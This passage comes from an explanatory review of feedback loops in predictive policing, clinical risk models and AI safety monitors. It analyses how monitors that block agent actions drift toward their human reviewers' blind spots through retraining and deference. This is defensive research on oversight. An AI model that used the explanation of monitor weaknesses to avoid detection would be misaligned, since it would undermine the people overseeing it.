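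Patrols also drifted towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios when the simulation used records of all crimes, but PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults. The gap sometimes narrowed for a time when new reports drew patrols elsewhere. The simulation treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, so it could not reproduce the distortion that Akpinar and colleagues found.

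*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from actual patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers were randomly given either an algorithm's map of 20 target areas or a human analyst's, without knowing which. The racial make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analyst's, but more crime occurred there, and the number of arrests per crime was no higher.

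This is good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more biased than an analyst's map did, but much weaker evidence about feedback. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, so an arrest for something else would not have affected its forecasts. Algorithm days and analyst days also alternated in the same divisions, so any effect of patrols on later records could have influenced both. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot show whether arrests were biased under both methods, and they are more pessimistic about systems that use arrests or discretionary offences as input. Akpinar and colleagues note that the trial's researchers had ties to PredPol.

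### From patrols to reviewers

In a monitoring system, reviewers' time corresponds to police patrols, kinds of case to districts, and confirmed flags to crimes that patrols discover. Complaints, accident reports and losses that customers discover later correspond to residents' reports, because they can reveal a problem that no reviewer looked for. They are also likely to reveal some kinds of problem more reliably than others. A customer soon notices stolen money but may never learn that an AI agent copied private files, so a monitor trained on complaints could become good at catching theft and remain poor at catching leaks.

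Reviewers usually record the flags they reject as well as those they confirm, which makes a runaway loop less likely. Engineers then know how many checks found nothing, information the urn lacks. A model trained with this information can learn the rate of problems per check, so extra checks on one kind of case need not make that kind look more dangerous. Engineers lose this advantage if they keep only the confirmed problems.

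A strict threshold makes the loop worse. In the urn model, a district with few balls still gets an occasional visit, and Ensign and colleagues' correction gives more weight to what the officer finds there. A case that scores below a monitor's threshold has no chance of review, so the correction has nothing to weight. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same problem in an AI system where one component decides which actions run. If that component wrongly scores an action as worthless, the action never runs and no outcome corrects the score. Choosing at random among the actions that pass the threshold doesn't help, because the rejected ones still have no chance of running.

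Patrols may also deter crime. Reports from a patrolled district should then fall, which would send later patrols elsewhere and weaken the loop. The evidence on deterrence is mixed. Akpinar and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots, and another in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no clear reduction. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations of tools such as PredPol have not shown that they prevent crime. The Pittsburgh officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so they would have added very little to any arrest records. Deterrence cannot weaken the loop in a monitor for medical scans, because reviewing a scan does not prevent a tumour. Fraudsters, however, may move to whatever kind of transaction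 gets the least scrutiny.

The biggest difference between policing and AI monitoring is how hard it is to find out what everyone missed. Police cannot go back and observe a street that nobody patrolled last week, and a survey of victims covers only the crimes that people noticed and are willing to describe. The operator of a monitor can often retrieve an unflagged scan, transaction or log of an agent's actions and have someone judge it. Choosing these cases at random gives each one a known chance of review, which both Begg and Greenes' method and Ensign and colleagues' correction need.

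## Predictions that change the outcome in clinical decision support

Rechecking an old scan can show whether a monitor was right, because its verdict had no effect on whether the tumour was there. A prediction about the future is harder to check, because acting on it can change the outcome. For example, hospitals use models to predict whether a patient will die or go into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. When doctors act on these predictions, the records show what happened afterwards, but not what would have happened otherwise.

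Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, contrast a forecast of rain, which has no effect on the rain, with a forecast that oil will cost more next week, which can raise the price by leading people to buy oil immediately. Predictions in intensive care are like the oil forecast because hospitals adopt them to change what doctors do.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

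Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a patient with severe lung failure who has previously had a stem-cell transplant. The patient might benefit from ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Because ECMO is scarce and often causes complications, the hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The loop then has three stages:

1. Engineers train a model on records from 2015 to 2020. It gives this patient a 9% chance of survival.
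2. Between 2020 and 2025, the hospital follows the model. The patient falls just below the cut-off, doesn't receive ECMO and dies, as do others like them.
3. Engineers retrain the model on these deaths. From 2025, it gives such patients a 0% chance of survival, so the hospital continues to exclude them.

This hypothetical example shows that even an accurate first prediction can start the loop. If 9 in 100 such patients survived under the earlier practice, some may have survived because they received ECMO. Once the hospital stops offering it to these patients, new records will include no such survivors. The model would also not reflect any improvement in ECMO since then, because no patient of this kind would have received it.

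By using the cut-off, the hospital also assumes that a poor outlook is a sign that treatment won't help. Suppose ECMO raised survival from 0% to 9% in this group and from 85% to 90% in another. It would save nine lives per 100 patients in the first group and five in the second, yet the hospital would offer it only to the second.

In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) had already warned of a similar loop in cancer care, where a poor prognosis might lead doctors to choose palliative over curative treatment. They thought the risk was greatest for systems that learn continuously.

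### Self-defeating predictions

A successful warning can look like a false alarm when treatment prevents the predicted event. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to develop septic shock. Without extra treatment, 40 of them would develop it, and so would 10 of the 900 unflagged patients. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of the 40 cases.

| | Without the extra treatment | In the hospital's records |
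|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who go into shock | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Share of flags that look correct | 40% | 20% |
| Share of shock cases the model flagged | 80% | 67% |

If the treatment had worked every time, every case the model predicted would look like a false alarm in the records. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh point out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that the more effective a model and the treatment are, the faster the model appears to degrade. A hospital that relied on its records might abandon a model that was saving lives.

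Retraining can turn this apparent failure into a real one. In the example, the new model would predict a 20% risk of shock for patients like those the old model flagged. If doctors gave early treatment only when the predicted risk was above 30%, they would stop treating these patients, and 40% would go into shock. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* (2021) describes the general problem mathematically. When a hospital replaces a risk score that already guides treatment, the new score's estimates are wrong because it was trained on outcomes that the old score influenced.

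### Accurate models that do harm

Monitoring a model's accuracy may not reveal that it is harming patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy. It decides to treat only patients with a good chance of surviving six months. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients would have benefited most from it.

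A hypothetical example shows how this could look like success. Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, which causes 10 extra deaths per 100 patients overall. It also makes the two groups easier to tell apart, because their survival rates are now 60% and 20% instead of 60% and 40%.

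Researchers often measure this separation with the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 even though the model hasn't changed and more patients are dying.

In other situations, a rising AUC is good news. The table shows what van Amsterdam and colleagues proved for a simple setting with two groups of patients, where doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one.

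| Patients treated under the new policy | Patients treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a bad predicted outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a bad predicted outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The second result concerns calibration, which means that predicted risks match how often the event occurs. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it has not changed outcomes, so it was no use for those decisions. The table would not be a reliable guide in real hospitals, which have more kinds of patients and mixed earlier practice, but it does show that a hospital needs to know how a model changed treatment before it can interpret a change in accuracy.

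### Simulated retraining after false alarms

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated the self-fulfilling loop with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. Their model predicted which patients would die. If it wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted it, the researchers changed the patient's recorded outcome to death, as though the doctor had replaced treatment with palliative care. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

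In the main experiments, the model initially flagged 20% of the patients who would survive, or 180 of 900 survivors per 1,000 patients. If doctors trusted every prediction, the next batch of records would contain 280 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 100. It would show no false alarms, because every flagged patient would have died.

With full trust, the model's false alarm rate on unaltered records rose with repeated updates. The AUC stayed roughly stable because retraining moved more survivors above the threshold without much changing the order of patients' scores. A regularly updated model did better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never changed, but only when there was no feedback; with feedback, it did worse. Retraining only on the past year's records was among the worst options, although earlier research had recommended it for keeping up with changes in hospital data.

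Adam and colleagues also varied how often doctors adopted the model's prediction instead of using their own judgement, from 50% to 100% of the time. This is the deference rate from the earlier model. False alarms rose more slowly when doctors deferred less often. Changing the doctors' own false alarm rate from 1% to 20% made little difference, which suggests that the model's initial errors mattered more than the doctors'.

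In another version, the simulated doctors trusted the model less as its false alarm rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not with another, whose errors did not show up in the data the doctors used to judge it. The simulated doctors still had an advantage over real ones, because they judged the model on its original, unaltered training records. Real doctors who looked at recent outcomes would see flagged patients dying as predicted, and might trust the model more.

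*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) used a second set of simulations to compare two ways of keeping false alarms out of the training data. One model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, but only half of them were recorded as deaths. Another model used a stricter threshold and wrongly flagged 10%, all of whom were recorded as deaths. The data for the first update contained about the same number of false deaths for both models, but the model with the stricter threshold deteriorated considerably more. The stricter threshold removed only borderline errors, while correcting half of the errors at random also removed some that the model had made with confidence. A reviewer who catches some of a model's confident errors can therefore keep out of the training data errors that a stricter threshold would leave in.

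The false labels were hard to find afterwards. Adam and colleagues tested three methods on income and credit-risk data. On the credit data, none did better than chance at finding labels that the model's own errors had corrupted. In both papers, a better approach was to exclude from later training every patient the model had flagged. But in the 2020 paper, this improved the AUC even without a feedback loop, so the benefit may be specific to these records.

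Both papers describe a worst case in which a wrongly flagged patient always dies if the doctor follows the model. Real patients often survive a wrong decision, so these simulations show how a loop could develop but not how fast it would develop in a hospital.

### Simulated retraining after successful treatment

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the self-defeating loop with records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. They divided the records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict deaths in intensive care. In the next period, they changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if doctors had acted on the warnings. They then retrained the model and repeated the process. The figures here come from the preprint, and the final version appeared in *Annals of Internal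 Medicine* in 2023.

The researchers set the threshold so that the model would catch 90% of deaths. In the mildest version, doctors prevented 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. After one round of retraining, the AUC was 0.74 and the model wrongly flagged 73% of survivors, compared with 0.82 and 56% without any intervention. Averaged over all rounds, it wrongly flagged 52% of survivors instead of 40%, and 59% when doctors prevented half of the predicted deaths. Most of the decline in performance occurred in the first one or two rounds.

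These effects are large for so few prevented deaths, and another assumption may explain part of them. To represent neglect, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly classified as safe. Catching deaths among patients who look healthy requires a much lower threshold, which produces more false alarms.

Vaid and colleagues also found that one model can damage the training data for another. Kidney injury can lead to death, so a model that helps doctors prevent it also changes which patients die. In their training data, 404 of 1,074 deaths were linked to kidney injury. When doctors acted successfully on half of the kidney model's correct warnings, the records no longer included 185 of those deaths. A new model trained to predict death then wrongly flagged 46% of survivors instead of 37%, while its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

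### Evidence from hospitals

These retraining studies used data from real patients, but the researchers changed the outcomes according to fixed rules. There is much less evidence from models in clinical use. *Validation is not enough* (2026), a study of how clinical AI performs after deployment, acknowledges that predictions may influence later outcome labels but does not model that effect.

Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, examined two models used at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For two and a half years, the number of readmissions relative to the model's predictions showed no clear trend, but it may have begun to fall in the last year of the study. Davis and colleagues explain that a fall could mean either that care had improved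 or that the model had become less accurate.

The second model predicted suicidal thoughts or attempts. For most of its first year or so, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021, that number rose to about 136. The hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients, and the number for the original group was 22. An apparent drop in accuracy can therefore have a cause unrelated to feedback, which makes feedback harder to detect in hospital data.

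Hospital records also suggest that models may partly repeat what doctors already suspect. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) analysed 42.9 million admissions to American hospitals. The researchers trained models on basic patient information and the charges for the first day, which show the tests and drugs that doctors ordered but not the test results. These models predicted deaths in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for published models that used full medical records. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of models used different patients and hospitals.

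A doctor who orders an urgent blood test for heart damage probably already suspects a heart attack. If a model raises its estimate of the patient's risk because of that order, its warning may look like a second opinion even though it is based on the doctor's suspicion. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues add that if the result is normal, the doctor may rule out a heart attack while the model still shows a high risk. A monitor can therefore lose independence from its users through its inputs as well as its training labels.

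### Recording treatment and estimating what would have happened

To correct for these effects, a hospital first has to record which predictions doctors acted on. Vaid and colleagues tried adding this information to the model as an extra input, and separately tried removing the affected patients from the training data. Both helped, but neither fully restored performance. Removing patients also removes many of the serious cases that are most useful for training the model.

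The extra input can also make predictions worse. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a model may learn to associate treatment with danger. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) warn in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that the model may then predict a higher risk for treated patients just as treatment is lowering their actual risk. In a reply to Lenert and colleagues, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) argue in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims…* that the model should estimate a patient's risk if doctors do not intervene. It could then estimate the risk under each available treatment. In the ECMO example, doctors would see the chance of survival with and without the machine, instead of one figure that mixes the two.

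Ansari and colleagues apply the same idea to checking a model already in use. They estimate how many events the model prevented and add them back:

true share of correct flags = observed share + (events prevented per patient ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the sepsis example, the model flagged 10% of 1,000 patients, 20% of the flags looked correct, and doctors prevented 20 cases, or 2% of all patients. The corrected figure is 20% + (2% ÷ 10%), or 40%. To estimate the number of prevented cases, the hospital needs to know how much the model increased treatment and how well the treatment works. If an extra 8% of patients received treatment and it reduced their risk by 25 percentage points, the extra treatment would have prevented shock in 2% of all patients.

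In simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the model's true performance. Without the correction, when the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct flags was off by about 65% of its true value. But the method assumes the model affects doctors only through its alerts and that the estimate of the treatment's effect is right. If doctors choose whom to treat based on signs that aren't in the records, that estimate may be wrong, and no test of the data can rule this out. The method also can't recover the missing ECMO survivors if the hospital never gives ECMO to anyone like them.

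### Withholding predictions from a random group

A hospital can avoid many of these assumptions by hiding the model's predictions for randomly chosen patients. Doctors still examine and treat these patients, but without the model's influence. The patients' outcomes show how accurate the model is, and comparing them with the outcomes of other patients shows whether using the model improves care.

Ansari and colleagues object on ethical grounds to permanently withholding predictions from some patients. Once doctors rely on a model as part of standard care, patients without its predictions may face more danger or receive less attention. The objection is stronger if doctors have become less vigilant because they expect an alert.

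One reply draws on Balcarcel and colleagues, who argue that hospitals should test prediction models much as they test treatments, because introducing one quickly for everyone assumes that it carries no risk. The radiotherapy example shows why that assumption is unsafe even for an accurate model. Until someone has shown that a model helps, patients whose doctors see its predictions are also exposed to an unproven intervention. This reply is strongest when a hospital first introduces a model and weakens as evidence of benefit accumulates.

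Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole hospitals, units or teams to use the model or not. They acknowledge that such trials can be expensive, slow or unethical, and that the model may be out of date by the end. A hospital could instead hide the predictions for a small share of patients from staff, but it would then learn slowly how well the model works. If it hid them for 200 of 10,000 patients and 5% of those 200 went into shock, it would have only ten cases to learn from. If the model had flagged eight of the ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

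Before introducing a model, hospitals often run a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions that no doctor sees. This avoids taking away a tool that doctors already rely on. The trial can measure the model's initial accuracy, but Adam and colleagues point out that it can't reveal errors that arise only once predictions influence the records.

### When a monitor blocks an action

Blocking an action is an extreme version of the self-defeating case, because a rejected command such as "git reset --hard" never runs and so has no outcome. In the sepsis example, half of the predicted cases still occurred, which showed that the model had detected a real danger. Blocking prevents any harm the command would have caused, so correct and mistaken blocks look the same in the record of outcomes.

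Ansari and colleagues' correction can't solve this. A hospital can learn from separate trials how well a drug works. But the harm that blocking prevents is the harm the blocked actions would have caused, which is what the monitor's operator is trying to find out.

The label for a blocked action therefore usually comes from the reviewer. This makes the worst case that Adam and colleagues studied more plausible for monitors than for intensive care. The reviewer's agreement is enough to turn a false alarm about a command into a false label, while a false alarm about a patient becomes a false record only if the patient dies. If reviewers defer to the monitor in 80% of cases, at least 80% of false alarms will enter the training data as real problems.

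Mistaken approvals are sometimes easier to discover than mistaken blocks. A user will probably notice if an approved command deletes a day's work, but may never learn that a blocked command was safe. When harm is visible, it is therefore easier to use outcomes to correct a monitor that is too permissive than one that is too strict.

Engineers can often run a blocked command on a copy of the project to see what it would have deleted, an option doctors don't have. This would not show whether the user wanted those files deleted, and it works less well for an email or a payment, where the harm depends on how other people respond. Operators could also let a random selection of flagged actions run, but the ethical objection is stronger than in medicine because a flagged command that runs may have no remaining safeguard, whereas a patient whose prediction is hidden still has a doctor. Such a test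 would be reasonable only for actions whose effects the operator can reverse.

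## What repeated retraining does to the pair

Engineers retrain a working monitor many times, and each version influences the labels used to train the next. Over enough rounds, a monitor that began better than its reviewers can end up sharing their blind spots.

### A monitor that drifts towards its reviewers

In the earlier model, d is the reviewer's deference rate, and m and r are the miss rates of the monitor and the unaided reviewer. If the reviewer's decisions become the labels, a new monitor that reproduces them will have the reviewer's overall miss rate:

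m(next) = d × m + (1 − d) × r

This recursion is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that reviewers judge every case, that engineers train each monitor only on the latest labels, and that d and r never change. The table starts with a monitor that misses 10% of problems and reviewers who miss 20%. Its "missed by both" columns also assume that reviewers always miss the same 20% of problems, and that the first monitor's misses are independent of theirs.

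| Retrainings | Monitor misses (d = 0.5) | Missed by both (d = 0.5) | Monitor misses (d = 0.9) | Missed by both (d = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| 1 | 15% | 11% | 11% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 15.5% | 11.9% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 18.75% | 17.75% | 12.7% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 19.99% | 19.98% | 16.5% | 13.7% |
| Long run | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The monitor's miss rate doubles, but joint misses grow tenfold because retraining replaces the monitor's own mistakes with the reviewers'. After the first retraining at d = 0.5, the coincident-failure ratio has already risen from 1 to about 3.7. Escapes rise from 6% to 20% if a flag from either side can stop a case, and from 15% to 20% if the reviewer decides.

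Deference slows this drift. A reviewer who defers on 90% of cases supplies few labels of their own, so the monitor changes little in each round. If the reviewer always defers, the monitor stays at 10%. Deference still does harm, because it removes the reviewer's check on current cases. Retraining on the judgements the reviewer does make harms later cases, because the monitor loses its advantage over the reviewer.

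The same formula can also describe an improvement, since a monitor that began by missing 30% of problems would also settle at 20%. False alarms follow the same pattern, so reviewers who are worse than the monitor at finding problems but better at recognising harmless cases would make the monitor miss more problems and raise fewer false alarms.

### Errors that average out

The recursion assumes that a monitor reproduces the mixture of labels it receives. If reviewers labelled 30% of a certain kind of problem harmless, the next monitor would pass 30% of those problems. Many models instead learn the majority label for similar cases, which can make them more accurate than the people who labelled their training data.

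Suppose reviewers miss 20% of problems at random, because they are tired or click the wrong button. If they never defer to the monitor, 80% of the labels on every kind of problem are right. A monitor that learned the majority verdict from enough of these labels, and could distinguish problems from harmless cases, would miss almost no problems.

Reviewers' deference to the monitor limits this benefit. Suppose the current monitor misses every problem of one kind, and reviewers mislabel 20% of those problems as harmless when they judge for themselves. If reviewers defer on half of the cases, they will label 60% of the problems harmless, 50% through deference and 10% through their own mistakes. The majority label is then wrong, and the next monitor repeats the mistake. For the majority to be right, reviewers must defer on fewer than 37.5% of cases.

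Averaging does not protect against mistakes that reviewers share. If the monitor and the reviewers both have fixed blind spots, a monitor that learns the majority verdict takes on the reviewers' blind spots in a single round when they defer to it on fewer than half of cases. If they defer on more than half, it keeps its own. Real monitors probably fall between this sudden change and the gradual one in the table.

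### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues coined the term *performative prediction* in 2020 for predictions that change the data a later model will learn from. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on the subject. The hospital predictions described earlier are performative because they can change whether a patient dies. A monitor's verdict on an old scan, however, changes only the label and has no effect on the tumour.

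Researchers in this field call a model stable if retraining it on data it helped produce gives the same model again. A stable model can still perform poorly. In the recursion, the monitor starts with a 10% miss rate and becomes stable at 20%.

Earlier theory mostly guaranteed that retraining would settle down only if the model had a small influence on its data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that it can also settle down when the influence is large. One result is that when a language model is repeatedly retrained on its own output mixed with a fixed share of fresh data, the gap between the model and the source of the fresh data shrinks by a constant factor each round, however small the share. Without fresh data, the model doesn't change. The recursion between the monitor and its reviewers behaves the same way, with the reviewers' unaided verdicts as the fresh data.

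Hardt calls the source of fresh data a stable signal. If clicks on a platform depended 90% on how the model ranked the items and 10% on their quality, for example, repeated training would eventually rank them by quality. For a monitor, the stable signal is the judgements reviewers make on their own. Retraining leads towards the truth only if those judgements are right, or if some labels come from audits that neither the monitor nor the reviewers influenced.

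Hardt also shows that keeping old data slows the process. Suppose half of each batch of labels comes from reviewers' own judgement, and the original training set was as large as each later batch. A monitor trained only on the latest batch closes nine-tenths of the gap to its reviewers within four retrainings. One trained on every label so far needs about 126 retrainings. Keeping old labels therefore slows the decline of a monitor that started out better than its reviewers, and the improvement of one that started out worse. Discarding them speeds up the drift, as it did in the urn model of policing.

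### Better or worse with each generation

Reviewers may copy the monitor, ignore it, combine its verdict with their own knowledge and do better than either alone, or become confused and do worse. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) represents all of these possibilities with a single curve, called the collaborative characteristic function.

The horizontal axis shows how good a model's answers are when the model works alone. The vertical axis shows how good people's answers are when they have that model's help. A diagonal line at 45 degrees marks the points where the two are equal. The loop then works as follows:

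1. The company deploys a model, and the height of the curve at that point gives the quality of the aided decisions.
2. Engineers train the next model on those decisions. Sühr and colleagues assume that it reproduces them perfectly, so its quality equals the height just read off the curve.
3. The company deploys the new model, and the process repeats from its new position on the horizontal axis.

Where the curve lies above the diagonal, people improve the model's answers and each generation is better than the last. Where it lies below, people make the answers worse and quality declines. Where the curve meets the diagonal, quality stays the same.

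In a simple case of the recursion, with d = 0.5, reviewers helped by a monitor that catches 90% of problems catch 85% themselves. The next monitor therefore catches 85%, and its reviewers catch 82.5%. Plotting the reviewers' catch rate against the monitor's gives a straight line. It crosses the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, at 80%, which is what reviewers catch alone.

A more complicated curve can have several stable points, and the first model may determine which one the company reaches. Suppose people make the right decision in 85% of cases when they use a model that is right in 80%, but a model that is right in only 60% misleads them, and they are right in only 55%. A company that started with the first model would begin to improve, and one that started with the second would begin to decline. Engineers at both companies would see each new model agree almost perfectly with the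 latest human decisions. Sühr and colleagues conclude that a company cannot tell whether it is improving or declining unless it makes some effort to measure the truth.

Research on single sessions gives some reason to expect a decline when the AI is the better partner. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, mainly in tasks that required a decision. If the AI was the better one and the aided decisions were worse than its own, a model trained on them would be worse than its predecessor. But this is an average over many tasks, and some combinations did better.

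### An experiment with knapsacks

Sühr and colleagues estimated part of the curve with a puzzle that has a known best answer. Participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and had three minutes to pack the most valuable selection that a knapsack could carry. Each person solved ten of these problems. The researchers analysed 1,289 of the 1,408 people who completed the study, excluding those who had reloaded the page or used the browser's back button.

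Some participants received suggestions from one of six models. The weakest model's solutions were worth 72% of the best possible value on average, and the strongest model's were worth 92%. People who worked alone reached 90.9%.

With the weakest model's help, people reached 89.4%, which was 17.5 percentage points higher than the model alone. With the strongest model's help, they reached 92.6%, only about half a point higher than that model alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Sühr and colleagues therefore estimated a stable point near 92%. If the curve is right, a company could start with a model much worse than people and end with one slightly better than people working alone.

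The participants sometimes submitted the less valuable solution, even though the screen showed the value of the model's solution beside the value of their own. If they had always submitted the better one, the whole curve would have been higher, and so would the stable point. Reviewers of a monitor seldom have such an easy comparison, because their screen doesn't show whose verdict is right.

Bonuses made no clear difference to scores. The researchers offered some people 2, 10 or 20 pence for every percentage point they scored above 70%. Average scores ranged from 88.6% to 90.0% with and without bonuses, and the differences could be due to chance. Everyone in this comparison worked without a model, so it doesn't show whether a bonus would make people check a model's suggestions more carefully.

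The experiment also included no retraining. Sühr and colleagues trained all six models on optimal solutions, not on the participants' answers, and inferred the loop from the curve. Models trained on people's answers would probably make different mistakes, which might be harder for people to notice. The six models covered only the range from 72% to 92%, so the experiment could not reveal a decline that began with a worse model. The curve tracks average quality, so it doesn't show whether the people and the models failed on the same problems.

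### A ceiling on inherited bias

Models can also add errors that were not in their training labels. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied how far such errors can grow when people label some new examples and the current model labels the rest. They imagine a set of photographs of women in healthcare, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels every new picture "nurse". If there are as many new pictures as old ones, 83% of the next training set is labelled "nurse". A model that answered "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time would mislabel more pictures but leave the proportions unchanged.

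Their bound starts from the difference between the bias in a model's answers and the bias in the data that trained it. They call a model faithful if this difference is small. If each round adds h fresh human labels and k model labels, then however many rounds follow, the model's bias will differ from that of the original human labels by at most

(h + k) ÷ h × the initial error

With 100 human labels and 900 model labels per round, retraining can multiply the monitor's initial bias by at most 10 (1,000 ÷ 100). A monitor that at first flags one kind of transaction one percentage point more often than its labels justify could end up flagging it up to ten points too often.

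A simplified version, in which new labels replace the old ones, shows where the factor comes from. Each round adds up to one point of new error and carries over nine-tenths of the previous round's error, because the model supplies nine-tenths of the labels. The total is therefore at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 points. The limit would be 2 points if the model supplied half of the labels, and there would be no limit if it supplied all of them.

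This is an upper bound, and the actual error may be far lower. It measures distance from the human labels, not from the truth, so it doesn't include any bias that people already have. It also assumes that the model had no influence on the fresh human labels, which is rarely true when reviewers can see the monitor's verdict. If reviewers accepted that verdict for 50 of the 100 "human" labels, only 50 would be fresh, and the factor would be 20 instead of 10.

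The results of Taori and Hashimoto's experiments varied by task. In a test with small photographs, bias stayed stable and within the bound, although retraining on new data made the classifier more accurate and more biased. Gender bias grew rapidly in a model that labelled people's roles in photographs. Language models became more toxic and more repetitive, especially when the software searched for the most likely wording instead of sampling from the possibilities.

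As a remedy, they trained the language model until it fitted its training data very closely, which made its output more like a random sample of that data. Adam and colleagues, who ran the 2022 simulations of hospital retraining described earlier, gave nearly the opposite advice. They preferred simpler models because a complex model can fit the false labels that its predecessor caused. Fitting the labels closely keeps the proportions in the data stable, which helps if the labels are sound, but it also preserves any errors the monitor has already introduced into them.

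### A loop with people in it

People's own judgement can change too. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed this in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. The first followed a small bias from people to a model and back to other people:

1. Fifty people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
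2. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. On new groups of faces, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.
3. Fifty new people judged 300 groups each. They gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's, were "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last.

In the third step, participants showed the network's bias before seeing its answer to the case in front of them, so they had learned the bias from earlier cases and were not just deferring to that answer. A reviewer's judgement can therefore lose some of its independence even on cases where the monitor's verdict is hidden.

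Glickman and Sharot trained the network on four sets of labels to find out why it exaggerated the bias. In the table, "lean" is how many percentage points the share of "more sad" answers is from 50%.

| Training labels | Labels correct | Lean in labels | Network correct | Lean in network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| True answers, slightly altered | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
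| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

When the labels were almost random, the network learned little from the faces and could do no better than give the more common answer every time, like the model that called everyone a nurse. The same small bias barely mattered when the labels were accurate. Noisy labels may therefore be more dangerous than they look, because a model trained on them can amplify a bias too slight for anyone to notice in the labels.

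In the row for people's answers, the model was more accurate than the people whose answers it was trained on, but also more biased. Its accuracy and lean together imply that it called about 49% of the happier groups sad, compared with 40% for the people. On the sadder groups, its error rate was about 19%, compared with about 34% for the people. If happy groups stood for the problems a monitor had to find, the retrained monitor would be more accurate overall but would miss more problems.

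The effect on participants was weaker when the other answers came from people. Those who saw human answers showed no clear increase in bias and changed their answer in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those who saw the network's answers. Some of this difference came from how the answers were labeled. When the researchers presented the network as a person, its bias still spread, but first answers reached only 55% "more sad" by the last block. They also reached about 55% when the researchers presented human answers as an AI's.

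An accurate AI had the opposite effect. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going from left to right. Each person worked with three simple programs. One was always right, one guessed about 25 points too high, and one made random errors. People again answered before seeing the program's estimate. Working with the accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Working with the biased program raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In follow-up studies where each person worked with only one program, both effects grew with practice.

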